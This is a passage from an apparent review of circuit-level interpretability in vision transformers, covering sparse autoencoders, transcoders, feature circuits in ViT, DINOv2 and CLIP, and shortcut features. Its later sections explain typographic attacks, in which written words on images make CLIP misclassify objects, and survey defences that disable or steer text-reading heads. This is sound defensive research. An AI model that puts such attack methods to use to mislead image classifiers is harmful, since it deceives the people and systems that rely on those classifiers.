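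Most other recent work on connections in vision models uses learned features as nodes. Ding and colleagues trace weighted edges between transcoder features in CLIP and DINO encoders, and *DifFRACT* (2026) does so in an image-generating diffusion transformer. These graphs have far more nodes than Vi-CD's, but each node stands for something narrower than a whole head or MLP block.

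## Circuits made of sparse features

An edge in Vi-CD's graph shows that a later block uses an earlier head's output, but not whether that output represents fur, metal or text. Single neurons are smaller units than heads, but many are polysemantic, like the CLIP neuron that responds to both cars and boats. Researchers have therefore started to build circuits from learned features instead.

### Dictionaries for states and for computations

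The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share them. Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent fur, grass and wheels. It could represent fur as (1, 0), grass as (0, 1) and wheels as (0.7, 0.7), which makes the first neuron respond to both fur and wheels. An activation of (1.4, 1.4) could mean fur and grass together, each with strength 1.4, or wheels alone with strength 2. If most images contain only a few of the possible features, wheels alone is the better guess.

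A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from data and explains each activation with only a few of them. In the common TopK version, it turns an activation $x$ with $d$ entries into $f$ feature activations $z$, where $f$ is usually much larger than $d$, and then rebuilds $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Other versions penalise the use of many features instead of fixing $k$.

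A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2.$$

Unlike an SAE, which describes a state of the network, a transcoder approximates one step of the network's computation. A researcher can therefore replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features.

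### What Prisma's dictionaries showed

Training a dictionary for every layer takes time and expertise. Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 trained SAEs with Prisma, covering the layers of a base-size CLIP model and a base-size DINO model. They also released transcoders for CLIP. The dictionaries expand each 768-dimensional activation into 49,152 features.

These dictionaries are much less sparse than those for language models. Good SAEs for GPT-2 small use 12 to 74 features per token, whereas those for CLIP's ViT-B/32 need more than 500 per patch to reconstruct the activations about as well, possibly because ViT-B/32 divides an image into only about 50 tokens, so each carries more information. Joseph and colleagues also suspect that training methods designed for language don't suit images. Limiting CLIP's SAEs to 64 or 128 features per token still left some features polysemantic.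 A circuit that lists three features per layer therefore leaves out much of what the model represents.

As CLIP's class token gathers information through the layers, it activates a larger share of SAE features. In SAEs trained only on this token, fewer than 5% of features were ever active in the first four layers, compared with nearly all in the last two.

Joseph and colleagues also found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction sometimes lowered CLIP's classification loss. In the last layer, using 64 features for the class token lowered it from 6.7622 to 6.7578. They suggest that the SAE removes noise. But a model that gives 1,000 classes equal probability has a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.908$, and a model as accurate as CLIP should have a far lower loss. The loss was therefore almost certainly computed from cosines without CLIP's temperature multiplier. Without the multiplier,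 the loss can fall just because the reconstruction drops parts of the vector that are perpendicular to every class direction. Dropping them doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy would be a better test of whether the reconstruction helps.

### Circuits that stay with neurons

Two methods from 2025 build circuits directly from neurons in the MLP blocks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for a path with one neuron per layer. They score a set of neurons by gradually raising all of them from zero to their actual values $w_n$ and adding up the gradients of the right class's probability $F$ along the way:

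$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n} w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l} \frac{\partial F(\alpha w)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha.$$

The search goes through the layers in order and adds the neuron that raises this joint attribution score most.

The formula multiplies every neuron's value by the sum of all the gradients, so the score does not measure the change in probability that the neurons cause. Getting that change would require multiplying each neuron's value by its own gradient. The average score for a ViT-L/32 was 1.0086, but a change in probability cannot exceed 1.

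The interventions are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues either set the chosen neurons to zero or doubled them, then compared the results with those for the most active neuron in each layer. The table shows the change in ImageNet accuracy.

| Model | Most active neurons set to zero | Path set to zero | Path doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | +0.07% | −2.40% | +2.04% |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | −0.15% | −3.81% | +3.06% |
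| Supervised ViT-L/32 | +0.16% | −5.28% | +5.02% |
| MAE ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on labels | −2.80% | −26.50% | +7.28% |

A Base model has about 37,000 such neurons, and a path contains only 12 of them, so even the small drops are notable. Despite the gains, doubling is not a practical way to improve the model, because the method uses the correct label to choose the neurons for each image. The large drop for MAE suggests that pretraining affects how much a model depends on a few neurons, even after fine-tuning on the same labels. Wang and colleagues did not test CLIP.

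They also found that similar classes use similar neurons. This resembles the overlap between Vi-CD's circuits for related classes, but at a much finer scale.

*Granular Concept Circuits*, the method of Kwon and colleagues, can connect one neuron to several in the next layer. A connection has to pass two tests. First, setting the earlier neuron to zero must clearly reduce the later one's activation. Second, the two neurons must respond strongly to many of the same images, as measured by

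$$S_{\mathrm{SF}} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{source}} \cap \mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{target}}|}{|\mathcal{S}_{\mathrm{source}}|},$$

where each $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of images that activate a neuron most. For a photograph of a cauliflower, one circuit in a ViT-B/32 followed round shapes through several layers, with images of balls, hot air balloons and tomatoes.

Removing all the neurons in an image's circuits lowered accuracy from 76.61% to 58.47% in a supervised ViT and from 62.19% to 23.78% in a CLIP ViT. Removing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 77.19% in the supervised ViT and 59.75% in the CLIP ViT, so the circuits clearly contain important neurons in both models. CLIP's larger drop is hard to interpret because its circuits may contain more neurons.

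The second test makes the circuits easier to read, but it probably favours connections that carry a single concept over those that combine several concepts. For example, a whisker neuron and a stripe neuron could both contribute to a tabby-cat neuron while responding most strongly to different sets of images.

### From the class score back to the first layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* replaces neurons with SAE features at every layer. It applies the same method to a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, which makes it the most direct comparison of feature circuits across training objectives.

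The method has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer.
2. Average each feature's activation over all tokens, so that each feature becomes a single node.
3. In the last layer, keep the $k$ features with the largest estimated effect on the class score.
4. In the layer before, score each feature by its edges to the features already kept, and again keep the top $k$.
5. Repeat until the first layer.

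The score of an edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is an attribution-patching estimate,

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the class score and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a "green" feature has an activation of 3 and a median of 0. If each unit of "green" adds 0.5 to a "green apple" feature, and each unit of "green apple" adds 0.4 to the class score, the edge scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6.

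Step 4 matters because a feature can strongly affect the next layer in ways that are irrelevant to the class. Earlier methods for language models rank a feature by its effects through all later features, whereas this method counts only its effects through features already in the circuit.

Averaging over tokens makes the search much faster. The method needs one backward pass per feature, rather than one for every feature at every token, so it can build a circuit for an image in a few seconds. But the circuit no longer shows where a feature is active or how information moves from the patches to the class token. Averaging also hides differences in how features respond to context. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) scores SAE features in several CLIP encoders by how much they depend on context and finds two groups that play different roles in downstream tasks.

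Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the method also adapts a correction called LibraGrad. The correction removes or rescales parts of the backward pass through operations such as attention and layer normalisation, so that the feature contributions and a bias term add up to the output.

The SAEs do not reconstruct the residual stream perfectly. The researchers accepted an SAE if it left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. They kept the part it failed to reconstruct as an extra "error" node, so some circuits contain nodes that nobody can interpret.

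### Labels and faithfulness in three models

People labelled 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total. In a separate blind test, the researchers and 16 participants from outside the field found the supervised ViT's features easier to interpret than its neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some represented things like the gap between two objects.

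Early features mostly detect patterns within a patch. One feature in the supervised ViT's first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls within a single patch. Later features depend less on exact appearance. For example, one in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of various animals. In all three models, features broadly progress from colours and lines to objects.

The next table gives the faithfulness of the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. The "neurons" here are presumably single dimensions of the residual stream.

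| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, ranked by their total effect | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features, ranked by edges to the circuit | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, ranked by edges, with gradient correction | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

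Each percentage summarises circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them. So 94.1% does not mean that the small circuits shown in the paper, with three features per layer, recover 94.1% of the class score.

CLIP gains the most from using features. Its neuron circuits are only about 7 percentage points better than random ones, while its feature circuits are 55 points better. This suggests that individual dimensions are a particularly poor unit for studying CLIP.

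The supervised ViT has the highest score with both neurons and features. It may concentrate the evidence for a class in fewer units, but the test uses ImageNet classes, which this model was trained to separate. The SAEs also differ in size between models and layers. A test with classes that none of the models had trained on would give a fairer comparison.

### How the models recognise an apple, a clock and a goose

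In the supervised ViT's circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the features in layers 0 to 5 mainly respond to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds specifically to Granny Smith apples combines the colour and shape information. That feature persists to the final layer, where it has the largest effect on the class score.

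Many of the strongest edges in this circuit connect features with similar directions. These edges probably show the residual stream carrying a feature forward, rather than the model computing something new. Some edges do combine information. For example, two features in layer 3 have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with one feature in layer 4, while their sum has a similarity of 0.62 with it.

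The circuits for CLIP and DINOv2 show similar progressions. In CLIP's circuit for a wall clock, early features respond to the background, and later ones respond to the numbers, then the tick marks, and then round clocks in general. In DINOv2's circuit for a goose, the first features respond to white and grey areas and the edges of the eye. Later ones respond to an animal's eye, and then to the neck, cheek and beak.

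People chose the descriptions in these circuits after looking at the features. Each circuit shows how a model could reach its answer for one image, but the model can use a different circuit for another photograph of the same class. In all three models, the circuits for images of the same class become more alike in later layers, while those for different classes stay dissimilar.

### Curves and positions in all three models

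The best evidence that circuits recur across objectives comes from simpler features. Researchers had already found curve detectors in InceptionV1, and the supervised ViT has them too. Each detector responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles.

The supervised ViT builds these detectors layer by layer. Colour contrasts in layer 0 combine into a line detector in layer 1. Lines then combine into a curve detector in layer 2, and lines and curves produce a more complex curve detector in layer 3. This closely matches the sequence in InceptionV1, even though that network is convolutional. DINOv2 and CLIP also build curve detectors from lines at different angles.

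Position detectors respond to a patch's location, regardless of its content. In early layers, they respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and their patterns become broader in deeper layers. The supervised ViT combines several of them into a feature for the left side of an object. DINOv2 combines vertical position detectors with other features into a detector for background at the top and bottom of an image. In CLIP, a detector for the bottom of the image and an object detector contribute to a feature for background at the bottom.

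These results support universality for early visual processing, since models trained with labels, with captions and with neither developed similar circuits. But the evidence is mostly individual examples, and nobody has measured how many of the three models' early circuits match. Some similarity is also unsurprising, because all three models receive position embeddings and learn from photographs.

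### Graffiti on freight cars

Feature circuits can also reveal shortcuts. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the supervised ViT's "freight car" feature draws on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers also examined six other classes already known to have shortcuts, and found examples such as bird feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus for koalas and water jets for fireboats.

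For each class, they examined the circuit of a single image, picked one misleading feature by hand and ablated it. They then tested whether the model scored images of the real object higher than images containing only the misleading cue. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of the object scores higher than a randomly chosen image of the cue.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC over the seven classes |
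|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature ablated per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix, which uses each class's full training set | 84.8% | 0.917 |

Although the researchers found the feature from a single image, ablating it alone achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. Ablating other features from the same circuits would show how much of that improvement depended on choosing the misleading one. Cutting only the edge from graffiti to "freight car" would leave the graffiti feature available for other tasks, but the researchers did not test this.

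### Putting transcoders into CLIP

The residual replacement model skips over attention and MLP blocks, so an edge doesn't show which block is responsible for it. Transcoders model the MLP blocks, but circuits built from them are only informative if the transcoders can substitute for those blocks.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested this in CLIP. Their cross-layer transcoders predict the output $y_j$ of the MLP block in layer $j$ from features in that layer and all earlier ones:

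$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i\to j}.$$

These are the results for ViT-B/32 with 128 active features per token in each layer:

| Where transcoders replace MLP outputs | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 61.65% | 80.42% |
| Class token, all layers | 61.74% | 80.86% |
| All tokens, last five layers | 62.08% | 80.44% |
| All tokens, all layers | 51.12% | 68.90% |

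Ordinary transcoders, which use only features from the same layer, gave similar results. Most of the damage came from patch tokens in the earlier layers, where small errors can grow as they pass through later layers. ViT-B/16 was more robust: its ImageNet-100 accuracy fell from 84.34% to 80.94% when transcoders replaced every MLP output.

Success with the class token alone is weak evidence that the transcoders are good, because the direct effects of CLIP's MLP blocks matter little for accuracy and even a poor transcoder might do well. A comparison with mean-ablation would show how much the transcoders add.

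Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each layer's features contribute to the reconstructed output of the last MLP block. For patch tokens, most of the reconstruction came from the last layer's features, whereas for the class token it came from many layers. On ImageNet-100, keeping only the four layers with the highest contribution scores maintained accuracy at about 80.5%, while removing the highest-scoring layer lowered it to about 75%.

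These contributions describe the transcoder, which learns to use any earlier feature that helps predict the output. So an early feature may predict the last block's output well even if the block doesn't respond to that feature. Dropping a layer's contribution also removes its constant part, which may explain some of the fall in accuracy.

### From a picture of fire to "angry"

Ding and colleagues used ordinary transcoders to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract concepts. Such concepts, like anger, can't be photographed directly, and words for them are rare in CLIP's training captions. The researchers suggest that the models rely on metonymy, in which one thing stands for something closely related to it. For example, fire and an upset face can stand for "angry".

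They collected 269,610 icons for concepts that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture. Icons are useful because they have little background. A language model, GPT-5-nano, listed the icons' visible elements and sorted them into perceptual properties such as colours, objects, abstract ideas and text. On a five-point scale, people rated the match between icons and their concepts at 3.86, compared with 1.85 for random pairs.

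Each node in the circuit is a transcoder feature. The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times its effect on $t$:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} \approx a_s\,\big(f^{\,s}_{\mathrm{dec}}\cdot f^{\,t}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big).$$

Here $f^{\,s}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that $s$ writes and $f^{\,t}_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction that $t$ reads. Their dot product is the same for every image. The approximation treats layer normalisation as a simple rescaling and holds the set of active features fixed.

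Ding and colleagues start from the concept's logit and follow all edges with positive weights back to the input. They leave out negative edges, so the circuits do not show how the model rules out competing concepts. The average circuit has 162 features.

To measure a feature's importance, they introduce MassFlow. The logit starts with a MassFlow of 1, and each node divides its own among the nodes that feed into it, in proportion to their edge weights:

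$$\mathrm{MF}(s) = \sum_{t}\frac{A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{s'}A_{s'\to t}}\,\mathrm{MF}(t).$$

A feature's MassFlow is the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit passes through it. Each step of the walk follows an incoming edge with probability proportional to the edge's weight.

Perceptual features such as colours and simple shapes have the largest share of MassFlow throughout CLIP, while the shares of objects, abstract ideas and text grow gradually with depth. In one path, a feature labelled "snowflake, white" leads to the concept "merry". Not every path moves steadily from concrete to abstract. Some early features are already close in meaning to the target, and on some paths the similarity falls before rising again.

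The labels come from correlations between a feature's activations and the elements listed for the icons. For each image, Ding and colleagues keep only the labels for elements present in it. This helps with polysemantic features, but it also means the labels will fit the image even if the feature responds to something else.

They therefore asked people to judge 300 links between important concrete features and abstract targets. Among the links on which most annotators agreed, 74.6% had a feature specifically related to the target, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. The annotators classified 45.6% of the links as metonymic. The concrete features are usually relevant to the concept, but fewer than half fit the proposed explanation exactly.

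### Noise in the circuit and words in captions

To test whether the circuits affect predictions, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the outputs of features on the most important paths. With a noise level of 3 and enough features to cover 50% of the MassFlow, the negative log-likelihood of the right concept rose by more than 2, so its probability fell to less than a seventh of its original value. At the highest noise level, adding noise to even the smallest set of circuit features raised the negative log-likelihood by about 1.45 on average, while adding noise to the same number of features outside the circuit never raised it by more than 0.0058.

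The size of that difference may be partly due to a weak control. About 95% of CLIP's transcoder features are inactive for any one image, so most randomly chosen features contribute nothing. If the noise scales with a feature's output, which the paper leaves unclear, the inactive ones would receive almost none. A stricter control would use equally active features from outside the circuit.

CLIP might connect fire with "angry" simply because the two words often appear in the same captions. To check this, Ding and colleagues measured how much more often such word pairs occur together in the training captions than chance would predict, and compared this with the concrete concept's MassFlow in the circuits. The average rank correlation was between 0.066 and 0.075, and almost none of the results for individual concepts remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

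They reasonably conclude that the circuits do not simply reproduce word statistics, but errors in the labels or in MassFlow would also weaken the correlation. The test also misses associations between captions and the contents of images. For example, the caption for a picture of flames might include "angry customer" but not mention fire.

DINOv2 had similar patterns across layers and feature types, even though it was trained without captions. This suggests that language supervision isn't necessary for linking concrete cues to abstract categories, although Ding and colleagues had to supply DINOv2's categories themselves.

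### Early MassFlow and late direct effects

In CLIP, MassFlow peaks in layers 0–1 and 4–5 and drops sharply after layer 6. Gandelsman and colleagues found that nearly all of the direct effect on CLIP's output comes from the last four attention layers. The two results are compatible because MassFlow traces information back through the network, while a direct effect includes only what a component writes straight into the output.

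Suppose an early feature activates a middle feature, which activates a late one. The late feature directly supplies 60% of the logit, and the middle feature the other 40%.

| Feature | Share of the logit written directly | MassFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0% | 1.0 |
| Middle | 40% | 1.0 |
| Late | 60% | 0.6 |

The early feature has the highest possible MassFlow, although it writes nothing directly to the logit. The MassFlow values add up to 2.6 because MassFlow counts the same credit at every feature it passes through. A layer's total therefore measures how much of the credit passes through its features, not how much the layer adds directly to the logit.

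The two studies also measure different parts of the model. Ding and colleagues use only MLP features as nodes, so the attention heads that contribute most of CLIP's final embedding cannot receive any MassFlow. The second-order effects of neurons fall between the two measures because they trace information back one step further than direct effects do.

The low MassFlow in late layers means that few of the traced routes pass through late MLP features, which fits the small direct effect that Gandelsman and colleagues measured for CLIP's MLP blocks. It does not mean that the late layers are unimportant.

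## How CLIP reads text in images, and how that route can be weakened

A typographic attack puts a word on an image so that the model names the word instead of the object. Circuit researchers find this error convenient to trace because the object stays in view and the same image without the word serves as a control. Researchers have found and weakened parts of OpenCLIP that carry information about written words to the class scores, mostly with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. At least one of these defences also makes the model much worse at reading text that matters.

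### Why caption training rewards reading

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) described these attacks in the Distill article *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied a version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder and found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One neuron responded to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". In their best-known attack, a paper label reading "iPod" made the model classify an apple as an iPod.

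Caption training encourages CLIP to read text because captions often repeat words visible in the image, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* found in LAION-2B. Suppose a batch contains several photographs of camera lenses and one caption names the brand. An encoder that reads the brand name on the lens can match that caption to the right photograph more reliably than one that recognises only lenses.

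The loss also does little to make the encoder represent a written word differently from the thing it names. Photographs of an orange and of a sign reading "orange" may both have captions containing "orange", so training moves both image embeddings towards similar text embeddings.

### Heads that carry words to the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where a vision transformer's class token picks up a written word. They wrote the name of a wrong class on each image in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Then they trained linear classifiers on the class token after every layer of five OpenCLIP models, some to predict the object and others to predict the written class.

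Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, climbed sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the end. Attention blocks raised both accuracies and MLP blocks tended to lower them, so Hufe and colleagues focused their search on the attention heads.

They scored each head by how much of its attention to the patches falls on writing:

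$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}.$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch $t$ of image $x$. The score excludes the class token's attention to itself. If, in one head, the class token's attention is 0.4 to itself, 0.45 to patches with writing and 0.15 to other patches, the image adds 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 to the score. The images are 10,000 photographs with writing added along the bottom, so that its location is known.

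In the ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. Head 5 in layer 6 scored highest. This head gives more attention to the patches when an image contains writing, and otherwise more to the class token. It also attended to the patches in some unaltered ImageNet photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags.

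The defence goes through the heads in order of score and sets each head's contribution to the class token to zero. It keeps the change if accuracy on attacked images improves, and it stops when accuracy on clean images would fall by a full percentage point or when too many heads in a row bring no improvement. The procedure disabled 8 heads in the ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in the larger models. The 29 heads disabled in ViT-L are 7.6% of its total. The paper's figure of 10.1% is based on 12 heads per layer, but ViT-L has 16.

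On the attacked images, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 66.8% for ViT-B and from 61.9% to 78.6% for ViT-bigG, the largest model. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than one percentage point.

Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention by fixing the selected heads' attention to the class token at a value $\alpha$ and scaling their attention to the patches to sum to $1-\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack, and lowering $\alpha$ strengthened it. Because the effect reverses with the direction of the change, general damage to the model is a poor explanation for it.

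### Attention to text and content from text

A head can attend to a word without passing on what the word says. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore score attention and content together. They pick a direction $u$ in a head's output space and let $V_j$ be the amount of $u$ that the head would take from patch $j$. The head's output along $u$ is $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$. If $s_j$ is the attention score of patch $j$ before normalisation, then

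$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F).$$

Suppose a head splits its attention equally between a patch with writing, where $V = 3$, and a patch without, where $V = 1$. Then $F = 2$, and the patch with writing gets 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. If both patches had $V = 2$, each would get 0, even with the same attention weights.

The directions come from random sampling, so the method needs no training. It works inside single heads because their outputs have few dimensions, which gives a random direction a better chance of lining up with a feature. If a fraction $p$ of random directions gives a clear signal, finding at least one with probability $P$ takes

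$$K \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $p$ = 1% and $P$ = 95%, that is 299. But $p$ depends on how much other features interfere, so the formula alone does not tell us how many samples a real head needs. Liu and colleagues then redirect the selected heads' attention from the patches to the class token, as in Dyslexify with $\alpha = 1$.

A follow-up by the same group, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, replaces the random directions with transcoder features learned separately for each head. It searches only the last fifth of the layers and ranks the heads in two ways. Text attribution uses the gradient described above to measure how much a head's features draw on patches with writing. The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that most activate a feature. Text features tend to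 score low because the images that activate them may have nothing in common except writing.

The follow-up paper also includes a control with random heads, which *Dyslexify* lacks. On ImageNet images to which an image-editing model had added signs, watermarks and other writing, disabling the heads with low Clarity Scores raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper compares this with disabling random sets of late heads, using 20 sets per model. The average gain from the random sets never exceeded 7.9 points and was negative for three of the five models. Disabling random heads also lowered accuracy on clean images by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points. In ViT-bigG, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected heads, so one or two random sets would have been a poor control.

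The selected heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms words. Scoring heads with scrambled letter shapes gave almost the same ranking as scoring them with real words in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.978) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.794). The score measures only how much the heads draw on the patches containing writing, so they may still write different vectors for different words.

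In ViT-B/16, a blank border predicted which heads mattered about as well as a border with words did (correlations of about 0.55 for blank and 0.569 for words). Some of this model's "text heads" may therefore simply respond to the edges of an image. In ViT-H/14, borders without writing had little predictive value.

### Steering the connections that carry a word

Żukowska and colleagues use Vi-CD to find connections instead of whole heads. They reverse the usual roles of the images, so the image with writing is the clean input and the same image without writing is the corrupted one. The search therefore keeps the connections that carry the written word.

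They built circuits for 13 words that work well as attacks on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. Some words work much better than others. In a trial of 29 words written in large letters, "orange" became the top prediction for 56.5% of images and "projectile" for none.

For each component in the circuit and each token position $p$, Żukowska and colleagues scale the component's outputs with and without the writing to length one, subtract one from the other, and average the difference over many images. The result, $v_p$, is the direction in which writing pushes the output. Steering removes part of it:

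$$h_p' = h_p - \alpha\,\max(0,\,c_p)\,v_p, \qquad c_p = \frac{h_p\cdot v_p}{\|v_p\|^2+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $h_p$ is the component's original output, $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose $h_p = (3, 4)$ and $v_p = (0, 2)$. Then $c_p = 8/4 = 2$, and steering changes the output to (3, 0) with $\alpha = 1$ or (3, 2) with $\alpha = 0.5$. Steering does not change an output of (3, −4), because it points away from the text direction.

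| Measure, before → after steering | Large text | Many small texts | Text along the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (the word is the top prediction) | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the strength at which attack success falls by 90%, so the low success rates partly reflect that choice. The drop in clean accuracy is more informative. It is about one point for large and small text but seven points for text along the border, and they attribute the larger drop to the more intrusive corruption.

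Despite the column headings, the test images in all three columns of the steering results probably had large text, and only the images used to find the circuits and directions differed. In the trial of single words, "whistle" fooled the model on 42.6% of images as large text, 64.1% as small text and 66.0% along the border. In the steering results, its success rate before steering is 42% to 43% in all three columns, and other words show the same pattern. If the test images did all have large text, circuits found with border text also work against large text, but the experiment does not show that steering stops border text.

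Steering circuit edges lowered attack success much more, and more consistently, than steering the same number of random edges. Steering random edges from outside the circuit was even less effective, and in some settings, steering them strongly up to the middle layers raised attack success.

In a related test, Żukowska and colleagues steered CLIP using circuits for three weapon classes, to stop it from matching harmless images to captions with added danger words. Such matches fell from 11.68% to about 5% with the circuits and to about 9% with random edges. Since steering random edges also has some effect, only the further drop of about 4 percentage points is evidence for the circuits.

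Each word was tested with circuits built for that word, so these results also do not show whether steering against "orange" would protect against "church". Hufe and colleagues, by contrast, disabled the same heads for every word.

### Early connections and late heads

The three accounts place the mechanism at different depths. Hufe and colleagues found their highest-scoring heads in the second half of the network, and the label-free method finds useful heads in the last fifth. Żukowska and colleagues report that steering only the connections into early layers lowers attack success substantially.

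These findings are compatible if CLIP reads text in several steps. Hufe and colleagues' classifiers used only the class token, so they could not detect a word that was still in the patch tokens. Early layers could assemble strokes and letters in the patch tokens, and later heads could then move the result to the class token. Steering changes patch tokens as well, so it could disrupt the early steps and leave no result for the later heads to move.

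Comparing the two head-based methods suggests that blocking the route at different points has a similar effect. The label-free method considers only heads in the last fifth of the layers, which excludes head 5 of layer 6 in a 12-layer model, although the two methods' sets of heads may overlap in the last layers. Both protect ViT-B/16 about equally well. On the images with generated writing, accuracy was 73.5% with Dyslexify and 73.2% or 74.2% with the label-free method, depending on the score.

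So all three accounts can be right about where an intervention works, as long as they aren't each read as locating the only place where CLIP processes text. *Label-Free Localization* itself shows that two heads in ViT-B/16 cover different words. Head 7 in layer 10 covered the word "cauliflower" in one image but missed "pot" in another, and head 11 in layer 11 did roughly the opposite.

Nobody has tested the link between the early and late stages. One could steer the early connections and record where the later text heads attend. If those heads depend on early processing, their attention should return to the class token, where it stays on images without writing. The experiment should use a single model, because Żukowska and colleagues' ViT-B/32 was trained on DataComp, while the label-free study used models trained on LAION-2B.

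### Words in icons, and models trained without captions

Ding and colleagues' icon dataset provides evidence about text features in the MLP blocks. Besides ordinary icons, it includes images that consist mainly of the concept's name and images that combine the name with a picture. Ding and colleagues traced paths through transcoder features and grouped these paths by the kinds of feature they contain.

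For icons that consist mainly of a word, a distinct group of paths starts with perceptual features and ends with text features. In one path to the concept "bang", the labels go from "black, stroke" through "cartoon, bright" to "font". This sequence resembles the proposed order of strokes before words, but the labels are not enough to establish that the "font" feature identifies the particular word.

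The text-dominated paths were much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions. The different class vectors complicate this comparison, and so does the scarcity of text in the dataset. Only 1.4% of the images consist mainly of a word, and another 1.5% combine a word with a picture. A DINOv2 prototype that averages a concept's reference images will therefore mostly represent pictures, and few text features would contribute to it even if DINOv2 could read text.

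A test of the Clarity Score gives separate evidence, without using class vectors, that CLIP groups images by the words written in them. The follow-up paper computed the score on images with added words from a list of five. The score's correlation with the heads' measured importance in ViT-B/16 fell from 0.611 to 0.166, because this grouping made text features look as coherent as object features. Measuring similarity with DINOv2 embeddings instead gave a correlation of 0.592, which suggests that DINOv2 groups images by shared words much less than CLIP does.

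Together, the two results suggest that training with captions creates or greatly strengthens the textual route. DINOv2 may still respond to writing to some degree, since letters are also visual patterns.

Much less is known about how typographic attacks affect supervised classifiers. Żukowska and colleagues found object circuits in a supervised ViT-B but tested typographic attacks only on OpenCLIP, and Hufe and colleagues studied only CLIP-style models. Training on ImageNet labels can teach a model to use writing that goes with a class, such as lettering on a particular kind of shop. But it would connect the written word "orange" to the fruit only if the two appeared together in photographs, so attacks on supervised classifiers should be weaker. Researchers could test this by adding class names, and scrambled versions of the same size, to the same images for both kinds of model. The scrambled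 versions would show how much harm comes from covering part of the picture.

### Real photographs and lost reading ability

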